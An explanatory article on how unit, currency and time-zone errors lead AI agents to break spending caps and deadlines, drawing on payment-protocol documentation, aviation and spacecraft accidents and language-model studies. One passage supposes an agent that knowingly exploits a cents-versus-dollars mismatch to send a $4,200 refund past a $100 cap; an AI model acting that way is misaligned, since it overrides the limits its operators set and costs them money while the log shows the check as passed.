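# Unit, currency and time errors as a cause of limit violations by AI agents

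## What are unit and time errors, and how do they break a limit?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out requests by calling software tools, using each result to choose the next step. Businesses let agents issue refunds, book travel and pay merchants, usually under limits such as a maximum amount or a deadline. An agent can break a limit by pursuing a goal the limit forbids, or because a person or program mistook cents for dollars or London time for New York time.

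The agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to a program, with named arguments. A tool's schema is the machine-readable description of the arguments it accepts and their data types. Glama's *create refund*, an entry in a public directory of agent tools, is a typical example. It takes a payment identifier, an optional reason and an optional amount. The unit appears only in the description of the amount, "in the smallest currency unit (e.g., cents)". The data type allows both 42 and 4200, though a schema can specify more than this one does.

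A limit is a bound that a user or operator sets on an agent's actions. Payment protocols have begun to standardize these limits. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* documents a restricted payment token for agents, with a maximum amount, a currency and an expiry time. Its sample request sets the maximum amount to 10000 and the currency to US dollars, which means $100 because the interface counts in cents. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes another open protocol, in which a user can sign a permission that contains a range for each payment, a total budget and a window of dates.

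### Quantities, money and clocks

A quantity is a number with a unit, such as 42 US dollars or 30 seconds. Its dimension is the kind of thing it measures, such as length or duration. Metres and feet both measure length, so a fixed factor converts one to the other. Converting litres of a liquid to kilograms requires its density, because volume and mass are different dimensions. Dollars and yen both measure money, but no fixed factor converts between them. Their exchange rate changes throughout the day, so a conversion is correct only for the moment its rate applies.

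Payment software often counts money in minor units, the smallest units of a currency in use. The dollar's minor unit is the cent, while the yen has nothing smaller than the yen itself. According to *Supported currencies*, by the large payment processor Stripe, an amount of 1000 therefore charges 10 dollars, and an amount of 10 charges 10 yen. *Currency codes*, by another processor, Datatrans, also lists currencies with three decimal places, such as the Kuwaiti dinar, where one dinar is written as 1000. The factor can also differ between processors. Datatrans treats the Icelandic króna as having no decimals, while Stripe acknowledges that the króna has lost its decimals but keeps the old two-decimal format so that existing software still works. An amount of 500 therefore means 5 krónur at Stripe and 500 krónur at Datatrans.

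Times cause similar problems. An instant is a single point in time, the same everywhere. A local time is what the clock shows in one place, and it identifies an instant only together with a date and a time zone. A duration is the length of time between two instants. Agentic Commerce's sample token expires at 2025-12-31T23:59:59Z, where the Z means Coordinated Universal Time, the world's reference clock. At that instant it is 6:59:59 p.m. in New York and 8:59:59 a.m. on January 1 in Tokyo. AP2 instead writes expiry as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. One of its sample permissions runs from 1777342357 to 1777345957, and few readers would see at a glance that this is one hour.

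A unit error is reading, writing or comparing a number in the wrong unit or currency. A time error is a wrong date, time zone, clock unit or elapsed time in an agent's reasoning or tool call. An agent that read the New Year's Eve deadline as New York time would keep trying to buy for five hours after its permission had run out. If a program wrote the AP2 expiry in milliseconds, as JavaScript programs commonly do, the number would be a thousand times too large, and software that read it as seconds would accept the permission until about the year 58,000.

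### A refund of $42

This example is adapted from the tianpan.co blog post *Your Tool Schema Validates Types, Not Units*. A shop lets an agent refund customers up to $100 at a time, and the operator stores the cap in cents, as 10000. The shop owes a customer $42, so the agent calls the refund tool with an amount of 4200. A small program checks that 4200 is below 10000 and allows the call. The customer gets $42 if the payment system counts in cents, but $4,200, or 42 times the cap, if it counts in dollars. Even in that case, the log shows that the check passed.

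Both conventions are in use. Stripe counts in minor units, whereas PayPal's *Refund Payments* has a sample refund with the value "200" and the currency USD, meaning two hundred dollars. Another PayPal sample uses "25.00", where the decimal point gives a human reader a hint about the unit. But PayPal's published pattern for amounts also allows whole numbers, so "4200" is valid and means $4,200. An operator who moves an agent from one processor to the other can create the mismatch without changing the check.

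When the check and the payment system use different units for the same number, the real cap differs from the intended one. Suppose the agent sends the number *n* and the cap is *L* dollars. One unit is worth *c* dollars in the check and *p* dollars in the payment system. The check passes whenever *n* × *c* is at most *L*, but the customer receives *n* × *p* dollars, so the largest payment that can get through is *L* × *p*/*c*. With a cap of $100, a check in cents (*c* = 0.01) and payments in dollars (*p* = 1), the real cap is $10,000.

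| Agent sends | Payment system counts in | Check against 10000 | Customer receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4200 | cents | passes | $42.00 | correct |
| 4200 | dollars | passes | $4,200.00 | breach of the $100 cap |
| 42 | cents | passes | $0.42 | customer underpaid, cap intact |
| 42 | dollars | passes | $42.00 | correct, but the real cap is $10,000 |

In the reverse mistake, the agent sends 42 to a system that counts in cents, and a customer who expected $42 gets 42 cents. The error in the bottom row is easy to overlook because refunds keep coming out right, and nobody learns that the cap has stopped working until the agent tries to pay out more than $100.

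Real payment systems often have a second check. According to Stripe's *Create a refund*, the system raises an error when a refund exceeds what is left on the original charge, so a customer who had paid $42 could not get $4,200 back. The check would not stop a $42 partial refund on a $5,000 order from going out as $4,200, and it does not help with an outgoing payment that has no earlier charge.

### Where the error enters

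A unit or time error can start in the user's instruction. "Keep it under 100" doesn't specify a currency, and "book it before midnight" doesn't specify a time zone. The stored limit can also be wrong. If an operator wants a $100 cap but types 10000 into a field that counts dollars, thinking it counts cents, the cap becomes $10,000. Every later step can then work as designed and still enforce the wrong cap. The model may also write an argument in the wrong unit, for example by sending 42 to mean $42 when the tool counts cents.

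The last place an error can enter is the tool result that the model reads. A figure misread there can end up in a later call or affect the model's judgement of what it may spend. AP2's documentation shows how this could happen. Payment amounts in the current version are whole numbers of minor units, so 27999 means $279.99. But the readable version of a sample checkout lists a pair of shoes at 199.0 with the currency USD (AP2 leaves the format of checkouts to other specifications). An agent that copied 199 from the checkout into the payment would authorise $1.99. An earlier version of AP2 also wrote payment amounts in dollars, with 120.0 for $120, so examples of both formats are now in circulation under the same name.

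At any of these places the mistake can take different forms, and the repair depends on the form.

- In a misreading, the agent or program assumes the wrong unit for a number, for instance dollars where the tool result gave cents.
- In a wrong conversion, the units may be clear but the factor is wrong. An agent that has learned to multiply by 100 for Stripe, and does so with a refund of 4,200 yen, sends 420000 and pays out 420,000 yen.
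- In a wrong comparison, software or a model sets two numbers side by side without first bringing them to one unit. The refund check does this when the cap is in cents and the payment in dollars.
- With a missing unit, the number travels bare, and whoever reads it next has to supply a unit from habit or context.

Labeling a value with its unit fixes the problem of a missing unit. It helps much less with the yen refund, where the agent could know the currency is yen and still multiply the amount by 100.

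### Breaches and spoiled tasks

Whether an error breaches a limit depends first on its direction. A number that is too large can breach a maximum, and one that is too small can breach a minimum. The 42-cent refund stays under the $100 cap, but it would breach a rule that customers must receive at least $10. Some errors make a limit stricter than intended. If the operator stores the cap as 100, in dollars, and the agent sends 4200, in cents, the check blocks a proper $42 refund.

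When the check and the payment system use the same unit, a wrong amount from the agent cannot by itself push a payment over the cap. If an agent in an all-cents system sends 420000 for $42, the check treats the request as $4,200 and blocks it. The agent can still overpay within the cap, for example by refunding $50 instead of 50 cents. The most serious errors are therefore a unit mismatch between the check and the action, an error in the stored limit itself, and any misreading when the model's own understanding is the only check.

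*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) contains 596 mostly synthetic records of agents at work, with harmless instructions and no attacker. It sorts failures by consequence, covering those that could do serious or irreversible harm, such as erroneous payments, and leaving out ordinary functional errors. This category is broader than limit violations, because an agent can make a harmful payment by mistake and stay under its cap.

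A goal-driven violation is a breach in which the agent understood the limit and broke it to achieve something. Suppose a customer demands $4,200, and the agent knows that the cap is $100, that the check counts in cents and that the payment system counts in dollars. It sends 4200 to get the complaint off its list. This call is identical to the one the mistaken agent sent, and the shop loses the same money. The call does not record what the agent understood, which is the only difference between the two cases. The categories that Wang and colleagues use only partly capture this distinction. They put an agent that books a hotel when the user asked only for a comparison under one heading (the user did not authorise the action), and an agent that reports a $120 price as $90 under another (the agent got a fact wrong). But an agent can exceed its authority because it honestly misunderstood the request,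 so a lack of authorisation does not by itself show motive.

### Two accidents without AI agents

People make these errors too, even when they have competent colleagues and the numbers look reasonable. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss of a spacecraft to one file. Ground software gave the impulse of small thrusters in pound-seconds instead of the newton-seconds that the specification required, so navigators underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. These small errors built up over the nine-month flight. The spacecraft was meant to pass Mars at 226 kilometres. An hour before arrival, the estimate was as low as 110 kilometres, still above the 80 that the craft could survive, but a later reconstruction put the actual figure at 57. Engineers had noticed in April 1999, within a week of starting to use the file, that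 it understated the thrusters' effect, but they relied on e-mail instead of the formal procedure for anomalies. The spacecraft's own computer had used the right units throughout, and the investigators thought that comparing its data with the tracking data early on might have exposed the mistake.

Air Canada Flight 143 ran out of fuel on 23 July 1983 and glided to a disused airbase at Gimli, Manitoba, where everyone got out safely. Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructed the fuel calculation. The fuel gauges were blank, so crew and mechanics in Montreal used measuring sticks and found 7,682 litres in the tanks. They multiplied this by 1.77, the factor the fueller had supplied, and took the result, 13,597, to be in kilograms. It was in pounds, because a litre of jet fuel weighs about 1.77 pounds, or 0.8 kilograms. They subtracted 13,597 from the required minimum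 of 22,300 kilograms, apparently divided the remaining 8,703 by 1.77, and ordered about 5,000 litres. The aircraft needed about 20,000 litres. A second check in Ottawa used 1.78, which repeated the error. One technician there remembered the captain calculating a total of over 20,000 "units of fuel", and another said that the captain never named a unit. The crew accepted the figure, which was what they expected to see.

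Lockwood called the popular explanation, a metric mix-up, "simplistic and inaccurate". The flight had less than the minimum fuel because of an arithmetic error, but it also broke an airline rule that forbade take-off with all the fuel gauges blank, regardless of how much fuel the crew calculated was on board. The captain had read the rule and saw that it did not allow the flight, but believed that the maintenance centre could override it and had done so, when in fact it had not. Lockwood accepted this belief as "genuine and honest", although someone who knew only that the captain had read the rule and then taken off could easily have concluded otherwise.

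## Why do language models misread units and currencies?

Checking a limit means comparing two quantities. Before an agent pays $42 under a $100 cap, a program or the model itself has to decide which amount is larger. This is easy when both amounts are in dollars. If a tool result gives the price as 4200 cents, the model also has to consider the units, because 4200 is a larger number than 100 but 4200 cents is less money than $100. The people who fuelled Flight 143 made a similar mistake when they subtracted pounds from kilograms. Language models make such mistakes too, and recent experiments have begun to show how.

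### Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked seven open models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models were from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. They had to answer with one of the two quantities, without writing out any working. The questions covered lengths and masses, in metric units, imperial units or a mixture of both.

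To measure how close a comparison is, Sasaki and colleagues write each quantity as a number *r* with a unit *u*. They let *s*(*u*) stand for the size of the unit, so that if the metre counts as 1, the centimetre counts as 0.01. The margin between two quantities is then

log *r*₁ − log *r*₂ + log *s*(*u*₁) − log *s*(*u*₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, with logarithms to base 10, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0, or about −0.04. The minus sign means the second quantity, 1.2 m, is larger. A margin of 1 or −1 means one quantity is ten times the other, and a margin of 0.2 means the first is about 1.6 times the second.

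Accuracy fell steeply as the two quantities got closer in size. In one set of results, the model was always right when one quantity was more than ten times the other. It was right 87 or 88% of the time when the larger quantity was about 1.6 to 3 times the smaller, and 75 to 79% when the two were closer than that. Random guessing would score 50%. All seven models showed this pattern, however the question was worded. Models tended to do worse when comparing metric with imperial units than when comparing units within one system, and slightly better with "centimeter" than with "cm".

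Sasaki and colleagues did not test money, but the same formula applies. A payment of 4200 cents under a $100 cap has a margin of −0.38, and a payment of 9500 cents has a margin of −0.02. If models compare amounts of money the way they compare lengths, they will make most of their mistakes on payments close to the cap. Such a mistake would usually let through a payment somewhat over the limit. It wouldn't explain a refund of $4,200 instead of $42, which requires the model or a program to misread the unit.

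### Two shortcuts that conflict

A model can work out the margin between two quantities in two ways. It can convert both to a common unit and compare the results, or it can add the difference between the numbers to the difference between the units. Both methods give the same answer with exact arithmetic, but a model that only roughly estimates each difference will make mistakes.

Suppose a model compares two lengths using only which number is larger and which unit is larger. It will do well with 5 km and 3 m, where the larger number goes with the larger unit. But it can't tell the comparison of 110 cm with 1.2 m apart from that of 130 cm with 1.2 m, because the larger number goes with the smaller unit in both. The model would have to answer both the same way, and it would get one wrong, since 1.2 m is longer than 110 cm but shorter than 130 cm.

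When two nearly equal lengths are given in different metric units, number and unit always conflict in this way, with the larger number attached to the smaller unit. The units differ by a factor of at least ten, so the numbers must differ by about as much in the opposite direction. Likewise, a price in cents that is close to a cap in dollars has the larger number and the smaller unit.

To find out whether the models worked this way, Sasaki and colleagues built surrogate models, which are simple formulas that predict how strongly a language model favours one answer over the other. They measured this preference by comparing the probabilities that the language model assigned to the two answers. Each formula used different information about the question. They fitted the formulas to 20,000 comparisons and tested them on 5,000 others. The score, R², is the share of the variation in the model's preference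 that a formula accounts for, so 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These are the results for the smallest Qwen3 model on metric lengths:

| Information in the formula | R², all comparisons | R², close comparisons (margin within 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Both quantities in a common unit | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Which number is larger, and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |
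| Rough size of the number difference and the unit difference | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| All the shortcuts tested | 0.89 | 0.69 |

The exact margin is a fairly good predictor over all comparisons, as expected of a model that is usually right. On close comparisons it is almost useless, while two yes-or-no facts account for three quarters of the variation. When Sasaki and colleagues repeated the analysis with more flexible formulas, the exact margin gave the best predictions over all comparisons in one version, but the number and unit differences still predicted the close ones far better. Cruder shortcuts, such as counting digits, did much worse.

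A formula can predict a model's answers without matching what happens inside it, so Sasaki and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. They searched for one part of this activity that corresponded to the number difference and another that corresponded to the unit difference, then replaced each part with its counterpart from a different question. If the model relies on these differences, its answer should change to fit the new combination. In a test that used the same pairs of questions for every explanation, this happened 89% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Replacing the parts that corresponded to two converted quantities worked 81% of the time.

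The difference between 89% and 81% is not large, and the 81% suggests that the model also holds some information about the converted quantities. Sasaki and colleagues accept that exact conversion and shortcuts may coexist in one model. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar mixture with numbers that had no units. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without built-in reasoning, can say what 5.7 × 10² is and whether 570 or 580 is larger, but it makes many mistakes when asked whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. In models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, a simple classifier trained on the internal activity could identify the larger number more reliably than the models could, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacked the information it needed.

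### Correct arithmetic with the wrong unit

An agent often has to write a number into a tool call, not just choose between two quantities. Atta-Duncan (2026) tested this in *Same Quantity, Different Answer* with 3,600 short word problems. A program generated each problem with its exact answer, then rewrote the problem in equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 0.5, "twelve" for 12, or 200 cm for 2 m. In the unit version, the question asked for the answer in the original unit, so the model had to convert back.

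One of the five systems, Mistral Small 4, had serious trouble with this, and its accuracy on 1,000 problems fell from 98.0% with the original units to 69.9% with the converted ones. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by a factor of 100 and 99 by a factor of 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards that are each 330 centimetres long. The model correctly calculated 3630 centimetres but answered 3630 metres instead of 36.3. An agent that made the same mistake with money would turn 4200 cents into 4200 dollars.

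The other four systems had little or no trouble with converted units. Three versions of Qwen3.5 scored between 99.7% and 99.9%, no worse than with the original units. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, dropped from 99.7% to 97.1%, a small drop but too large to be due to chance. Mistral's errors were concentrated in two of the four problem types. It scored 44% when it had to multiply a length and 61% when it had to take a fraction of a container's capacity, but over 93% on the other two.

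Atta-Duncan ran Mistral and the Qwen models with their reasoning modes off. Mistral's typical answer to a unit problem was only 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), while the Qwen models typically wrote between 168 and 205 tokens, enough to show their working. Mistral may have failed because it skipped the conversion step, but Atta-Duncan did not test this directly. Mistral also got 13% of the problems with fractions wrong, even though it wrote much longer answers to them.

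An answer that is off by a factor of ten, a hundred or a thousand suggests a unit error but doesn't prove one. *KohakuRAG* (2026), which describes a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, treats any such ratio as a sign of a unit conversion error. In its example, the correct answer is 5,439,000 litres of water and the model answered 5,439. The paper says the model took "million liters" for "liters", but that mistake would produce a factor of a million. The actual factor of a thousand could equally come from reading cubic metres as litres or from dropping three zeros.

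Sometimes the software that reads an answer is at fault. Atta-Duncan's scoring program could not at first read numbers in the form 1.494 × 10⁴, so GPT-OSS-20B scored 1.7% on problems in scientific notation. When the program converted that notation before scoring, the model's score rose to 98.8%. Researchers studying numerical errors can easily count such failures against the model.

Words like "million" cause similar errors because they also multiply the number in front of them. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested translation between Chinese and English with text from real business data in *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models*. Chinese has words for ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), so a translator often has to change the number as well as the word. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, translated 74% of these large numbers correctly into Chinese and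 87% into English. In a sample sentence about a company's accounts, it changed revenue of $100 billion to $10 billion. The largest model in the same family, with 405 billion parameters, changed assets of $350 billion to $3.5 trillion.

### Currencies

To convert a currency, a model also needs an exchange rate. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models from 2024 for the economic output per person of 148 countries, in 112 currencies. When the question did not name a currency, the models answered in US dollars 80% of the time. When it did, their accuracy depended heavily on the currency. The average score was 62.5 for US dollars, 53.1 for euros, 38.7 for the country's own currency and 0.9 for the Sudanese pound.

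These scores measure how close the answers were to the true value, not the percentage of correct answers. A score of 62.5 means the models were off by 37.5% on average, with any error above 100% counted as 100%. So even in dollars, they often misremembered the figure itself. The size of the exchange rate also affects the score. In 2021 a euro was worth about $1.18, so a model that gave the dollar figure and called it euros would be off by only 18%. With Sudanese pounds, at about 300 to the dollar, the same mistake would produce an error of almost 100%. The higher score for euros therefore doesn't show that the models were better at converting to euros.

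Asking the question in the language of the currency's country didn't solve the problem. When Bui and colleagues asked in Korean, Llama 3.3 70B still scored 38 points lower for Korean won than for dollars.

Without step-by-step reasoning, models with 70 billion parameters or more scored 72% lower in other currencies than in dollars. The gap disappeared when Bui and colleagues asked them to explain before answering. Smaller models improved too, but they still scored 44% lower in other currencies. Across all the models, 91% of the explanations began with a figure in dollars, which the model then converted. The explanations also made the larger models' answers about four times as expensive to produce.

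The questions were about exchange rates from 2021, which the models could have learned in training. An agent making a payment needs today's rate, which it must look up because it can't work it out by reasoning.

### When the working already contains another unit

Step-by-step working can mislead a model if a step uses an unexpected unit. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school mathematics problem and asked them to finish it. In some of these partial solutions, the researchers had converted an intermediate result to a different unit. One problem asks how many minutes it takes to wash 64 windows if every four windows take 10 minutes. The original working reaches 160 minutes, while the altered version gives the same time as 9600 seconds.

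The two results are equal, so the altered step is correct but in the wrong unit for the question. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, worked out the 160 minutes again, converted them back to seconds and answered 9600. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given a similar problem in which 3 hours had become 10,800 seconds, went back to minutes and got the right answer. However, it described the 10,800 seconds as incorrect, even though they equal 3 hours.

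Aravindan and Kejriwal used 100 problems for this test. The table shows how accurate some of the models were with the original working and with the altered working.

| Model | Original working | Altered unit |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 97% | 77% |
| GPT 5.2 | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen3 235B | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral Large | 97% | 96% |

Changed units caused an average loss of about 9 percentage points, compared with 18 points for false sums in the working. But false sums mainly misled the small models, and size gave less protection against changed units. GPT 5.2 lost 7 points to false sums and 8 to changed units. Aravindan and Kejriwal observed that models often stop to check a wrong sum, whereas unit errors "frequently cascade silently" into the final answer.

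These figures probably overstate the problem. Many of the questions, such as "How long will it take?", don't specify a unit, so an answer in seconds could be correct and still count as wrong. With only 100 problems, a drop of two or three points is also only two or three answers. Still, the experiment is close to what agents do, since they regularly continue from figures that another program or model produced. An agent that has been working in dollars and gets a tool result in cents is dealing with the same kind of altered step.

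### Reasoning, calculators and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are small, and several date from 2024. No published test appears to isolate unit or currency errors in the most capable models of late 2026, or to measure how reliably any model compares a payment with its own spending limit. The evidence on reasoning, tools and newer models is indirect.

Models that reason before answering seem to convert units more often. Sasaki and colleagues looked at sample answers from a version of Qwen3 trained to reason at length. When asked to compare 4.597 cm with 46.431 mm, the model converted the first length to 45.97 mm and chose correctly. On easy comparisons, it sometimes also relied on noting that one length was far larger. They published examples but no accuracy figures for this model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

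Tools can also reduce these errors. *WirelessBench* (2026), a set of problems about radio networks, reports that when GPT-4o worked without tools, 23% of its errors came from confusing units or magnitudes, such as hertz with megahertz. Agents that could use tools made almost no such errors. Tang and colleagues found that ordinary conversion software corrected translated numbers better than step-by-step prompting or a reminder of the conversion rules. In their method, a language model picked out each pair of numbers from the original and the translation, and the software checked whether they matched.

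A plain calculator would not have helped Mistral with the carpenter's boards, because 11 × 330 is 3630. The model needed a tool that tracked the unit, or it needed to use the calculator to divide by 100. Another possible safeguard is to give a model the same question in several forms and compare the answers, but this did poorly in Atta-Duncan's test. Over 1,200 trials, the answers differed 122 times, and only one of those differences exposed a real error. But the test used problems that the models nearly always got right, so there were few errors to find.

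In the closest test of newer models, *TrustDABench*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models spreadsheets and data files to analyse with Python. After a model answered a question correctly, they altered the tables in ways that left the right answer unchanged and asked again. One of the twelve kinds of alteration converted figures to another unit and updated the label to match. Across all twelve, Claude Sonnet 5 got 9% of the altered questions wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro 12% and GPT-5.5 13%. These percentages also cover changes such as renamed columns and rearranged sheets, so they are not rates of unit errors. The most damaging change was adding rows explicitly marked as not being data.

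Two other sources suggest that unit errors account for a small share of failures in general tests. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of model failures across many benchmarks, reports a prevalence of 1.82% for unit conversion errors. *PhysElite* (2026) classifies 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to olympiad physics problems and attributes only 6% to numerical mistakes. Most of the rest came from misunderstanding the situation or applying the wrong law. The physics study has no separate category for unit errors, so some may be counted in other categories.

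Shi and colleagues also tested what models do when the data contradict each other, such as when a table gives two irreconcilable values for the same fact or uses one heading for two different things. The right response was to decline to answer or ask for clarification. The models averaged less than 0.5 out of 100 because they nearly always chose an interpretation and continued. An agent that finds a price listed as 42 in one place and 4200 in another, with no unit on either, may well do the same.

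## Why do language models misread dates, time zones and elapsed time?

A metre is always 100 centimetres, but converting a time can depend on the place, the date and the local rules for changing the clocks. The current time also changes while an agent works. A model can go wrong in at least five ways. It can make mistakes in calendar arithmetic, apply the wrong time zone, swap the day and month in a date such as 03/04, mistake seconds for milliseconds, or not know how much time has passed.

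### Calendar arithmetic

When clocks in New York went forward on March 8, 2026, the time jumped from 1:59 a.m. to 3:00 a.m. A model that adds a minute to 1:59 gets 2:00 a.m., a time that did not occur that day. On November 1 the clocks went back, so 1:30 a.m. occurred twice, an hour apart.

A mistake of this kind can lead an agent to break a limit. Suppose an agent may cancel a tour only if at least 24 hours remain before it starts, and the tour starts at 9:00 a.m. on March 8. If clocks go forward an hour overnight, only 23 hours remain at 9:00 a.m. on March 7.

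*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, a set of 10,500 test questions about calendar arithmetic. A program generated 10,000 of them. GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, wrote the other 500 to resemble everyday requests about schedules, billing cutoffs and deadlines, and three people checked them. The questions fall into 11 types, including ones about skipped and repeated hours, journeys across the international date line, working days, week numbers and phrases such as "two Fridays from now".

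The model has to answer in one line, using one of five forms:

- a date or a week number
- an instant, with its offset from Coordinated Universal Time (UTC)
- two instants, if a local time occurs twice
- an interval
- the word ABSTAIN, if there is no valid answer

The right answer to the New York example is 2026-03-08T03:00:00-04:00. The scoring software corrects small formatting differences, such as missing seconds, and then checks for an exact match. An answer that is a minute off is marked wrong, the same as one that is a year off.

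The researchers tested seven models, first with minimal instructions, then with the answer format and calendar conventions stated, and finally with solved examples of the same type of task added. The table shows the percentage of exact answers to the 500 everyday questions.

| Model | Minimal instructions | Format stated | Format and eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 73.2 | 73.0 | 67.8 |
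| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 57.8 | 63.0 | 63.6 |
| Phi-4 | 28.0 | 45.0 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.0 | 20.8 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 30.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.2 | 13.2 | 51.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 28.8 | 42.2 |

Two of these figures are misleading. Llama, tested in a version not trained to follow instructions, scored zero because it mostly repeated the question. GPT-5-nano's score fell with examples because only 412 of its 500 answers came back in that run, and the missing ones counted as wrong. Of the answers that came back, 82% were right, compared with 80% when it had two examples.

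Stating the format improved the form of the answers more reliably than their accuracy. On the generated questions, Phi-4's share of valid answers rose from 74.6% to 97.8%, while its share of exact answers fell from 40.8% to 35.8%. Qwen's exact answers fell from 18.4% to 8.4%. On the everyday questions, Phi-4 improved on both measures. A wrong time in the correct format is a particular problem for agents, because a tool that checks only the format will accept it.

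Some mistakes came from unusual offsets. Nepal is 5 hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, and models rounded the offset or applied it wrongly. Others came from the date line. Honolulu is 10 hours behind UTC and Kiritimati is 14 hours ahead, so their clocks show the same time, one day apart. Even with the format stated, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen each got less than 2% of the generated date-line questions right.

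Training on similar questions helped much less than it first appeared to. The researchers trained several of the small models on 60,011 more generated examples, and the four with usable results then answered 74.6% to 86.6% of the generated test questions correctly. On the everyday questions, Llama dropped from 86.6% to 39.6%, Mistral from 81.4% to 45.2% and Phi-4 from 74.6% to 36.6%. Phi-4 had scored higher than 36.6% on the everyday questions without the training, when the instructions stated the answer format. The generated questions about week numbers require an answer such as 2020-W53, while the 25 everyday ones require a date, but this difference could explain at most 5 of the 36 to 47 points these models lost.

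In the generated set, the answer key also lists the same instant twice for 964 of the 1,134 questions about ambiguous local times, so each of those 964 has only one answer to find.

None of the seven models is among the strongest of late 2026. Most could output only 128 tokens, which left little room for working, and none had tools. The researchers produced the answer key with a standard time-zone library. An agent that can run code could use the same library, but it would still have to supply the right place and date.

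### Time zones

Converting between time zones also takes knowledge of places. *Around the World in 24 Hours* (Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher, 2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families on more than 330,000 questions about 289 places. Each question gave the date and time in one place. The easier questions asked the model to repeat that time or to give the time there some hours later. The harder ones asked for the time in another place, either at that same moment or some hours later.

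The best model, Llama3-70B, got almost all of the easier questions right. It answered 56.1% correctly when it had to give the current time in another place, and 33.4% when it also had to add some hours.

Gaps in what models have learned about the places explain only part of this. When Holtermann and colleagues asked Llama3-70B directly for each place's offset from UTC, it was right for 90% of them. At that rate, it should give both offsets correctly for about 81% of random pairs (0.9 × 0.9), but it converted the current time correctly for only 56%. Adding the time zones to the hardest questions raised its score from 33.4% to 76.3%. Most of the improvement was for places whose offsets the model had already given correctly, so adding the time zones mainly helped it use what it had learned.

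To see where the conversions failed, one of the researchers went through a random sample of 200 wrong answers by Llama3-70B to the hardest questions:

| Cause of the error | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong UTC offset for at least one of the places | 48.2% |
| Failure to convert between daylight saving time and UTC | 25.3% |
| Right offsets, but the wrong difference between them | 22.3% |
| Other | 4.2% |

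These shares do not work out to whole numbers of answers out of 200, so the final count was probably smaller. They also cover only one model, from 2024.

Llama3-70B did best on questions about African countries and well on South America and the area around Russia. It did worse on North America and Oceania. Holtermann and colleagues had expected a bias towards Western countries. Clock changes may explain the pattern, though they did not test this. Most African and South American countries keep the same time all year, as Russia does, while most of the United States and Canada change their clocks. They found that the model was more accurate with place names it could predict more easily, which suggests that those names appeared more often in its training data.

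Time zones cause further trouble when a model has to plan around several constraints. *TCP* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 600 dialogues in which two people discuss a project with three tasks. The model has to work out the earliest time or date they can finish. Half of the projects take less than a day and involve time zones and working hours. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of these and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57%. GPT-4.1 solved 10% when it answered directly and 50% when it worked step by step. Written reasoning improves unit conversions by a similar amount.

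Ding and colleagues also counted failures by the time zone mentioned in the problem. Error rates were high for many zones, but a model could fail a problem for reasons unrelated to its time zone. Two cases they examined closely show the difference between failures caused by the time zone and failures with other causes.

In the first, Sarah works from 10:00 to 18:00 CET. Central European Time is one hour ahead of UTC, so her day starts at 9:00 UTC. The model used the two-hour offset for Central European Summer Time instead. It gave her a task at 8:00 UTC, before she started work, and concluded that the project would finish at 13:00 instead of 14:00. People make this mistake too, since many write "CET" all year round.

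In the second case, a different Sarah starts work at 8:00 a.m. Australian Eastern Standard Time. The model correctly converted this to 22:00 GMT on the previous day, October 20. But the project was not allowed to start until midnight GMT. The model overlooked this limit, scheduled the first task two hours too early, and predicted that the project would finish at 8:00 instead of 14:00. To someone who saw only the schedule, this could look like a time zone error.

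### Ambiguous dates and clock units

Most Americans read 03/04/2026 as March 4, and most Britons read it as April 3. If an American tells an agent to stop buying after 03/04 and the agent reads the date the British way, it will keep buying for an extra 30 days. The same ambiguity affects 132 dates a year. From the 13th of each month onwards only one reading is possible, and dates such as 03/03 are the same either way. Writing the year first, as in 2026-03-04, avoids the problem.

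A program that reads milliseconds as seconds can keep an AP2 permission valid for tens of thousands of years, while one that reads seconds as milliseconds ends it too early. AP2's sample expiry of 1777345957, in seconds since the start of 1970, is April 28, 2026. A program that expects milliseconds would read it as January 21, 1970, and reject the permission as expired. The rejection is inconvenient, but somebody will probably notice it.

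Errors in durations are harder to spot because the number itself doesn't look wrong. Suppose an agent may wait at most 30 seconds for a reply, and it sends a waiting time of 30000 because it assumes the tool counts milliseconds. If the tool counts seconds, it will wait 8 hours and 20 minutes.

No published test appears to measure how often models confuse the order of a date or the unit of a clock.

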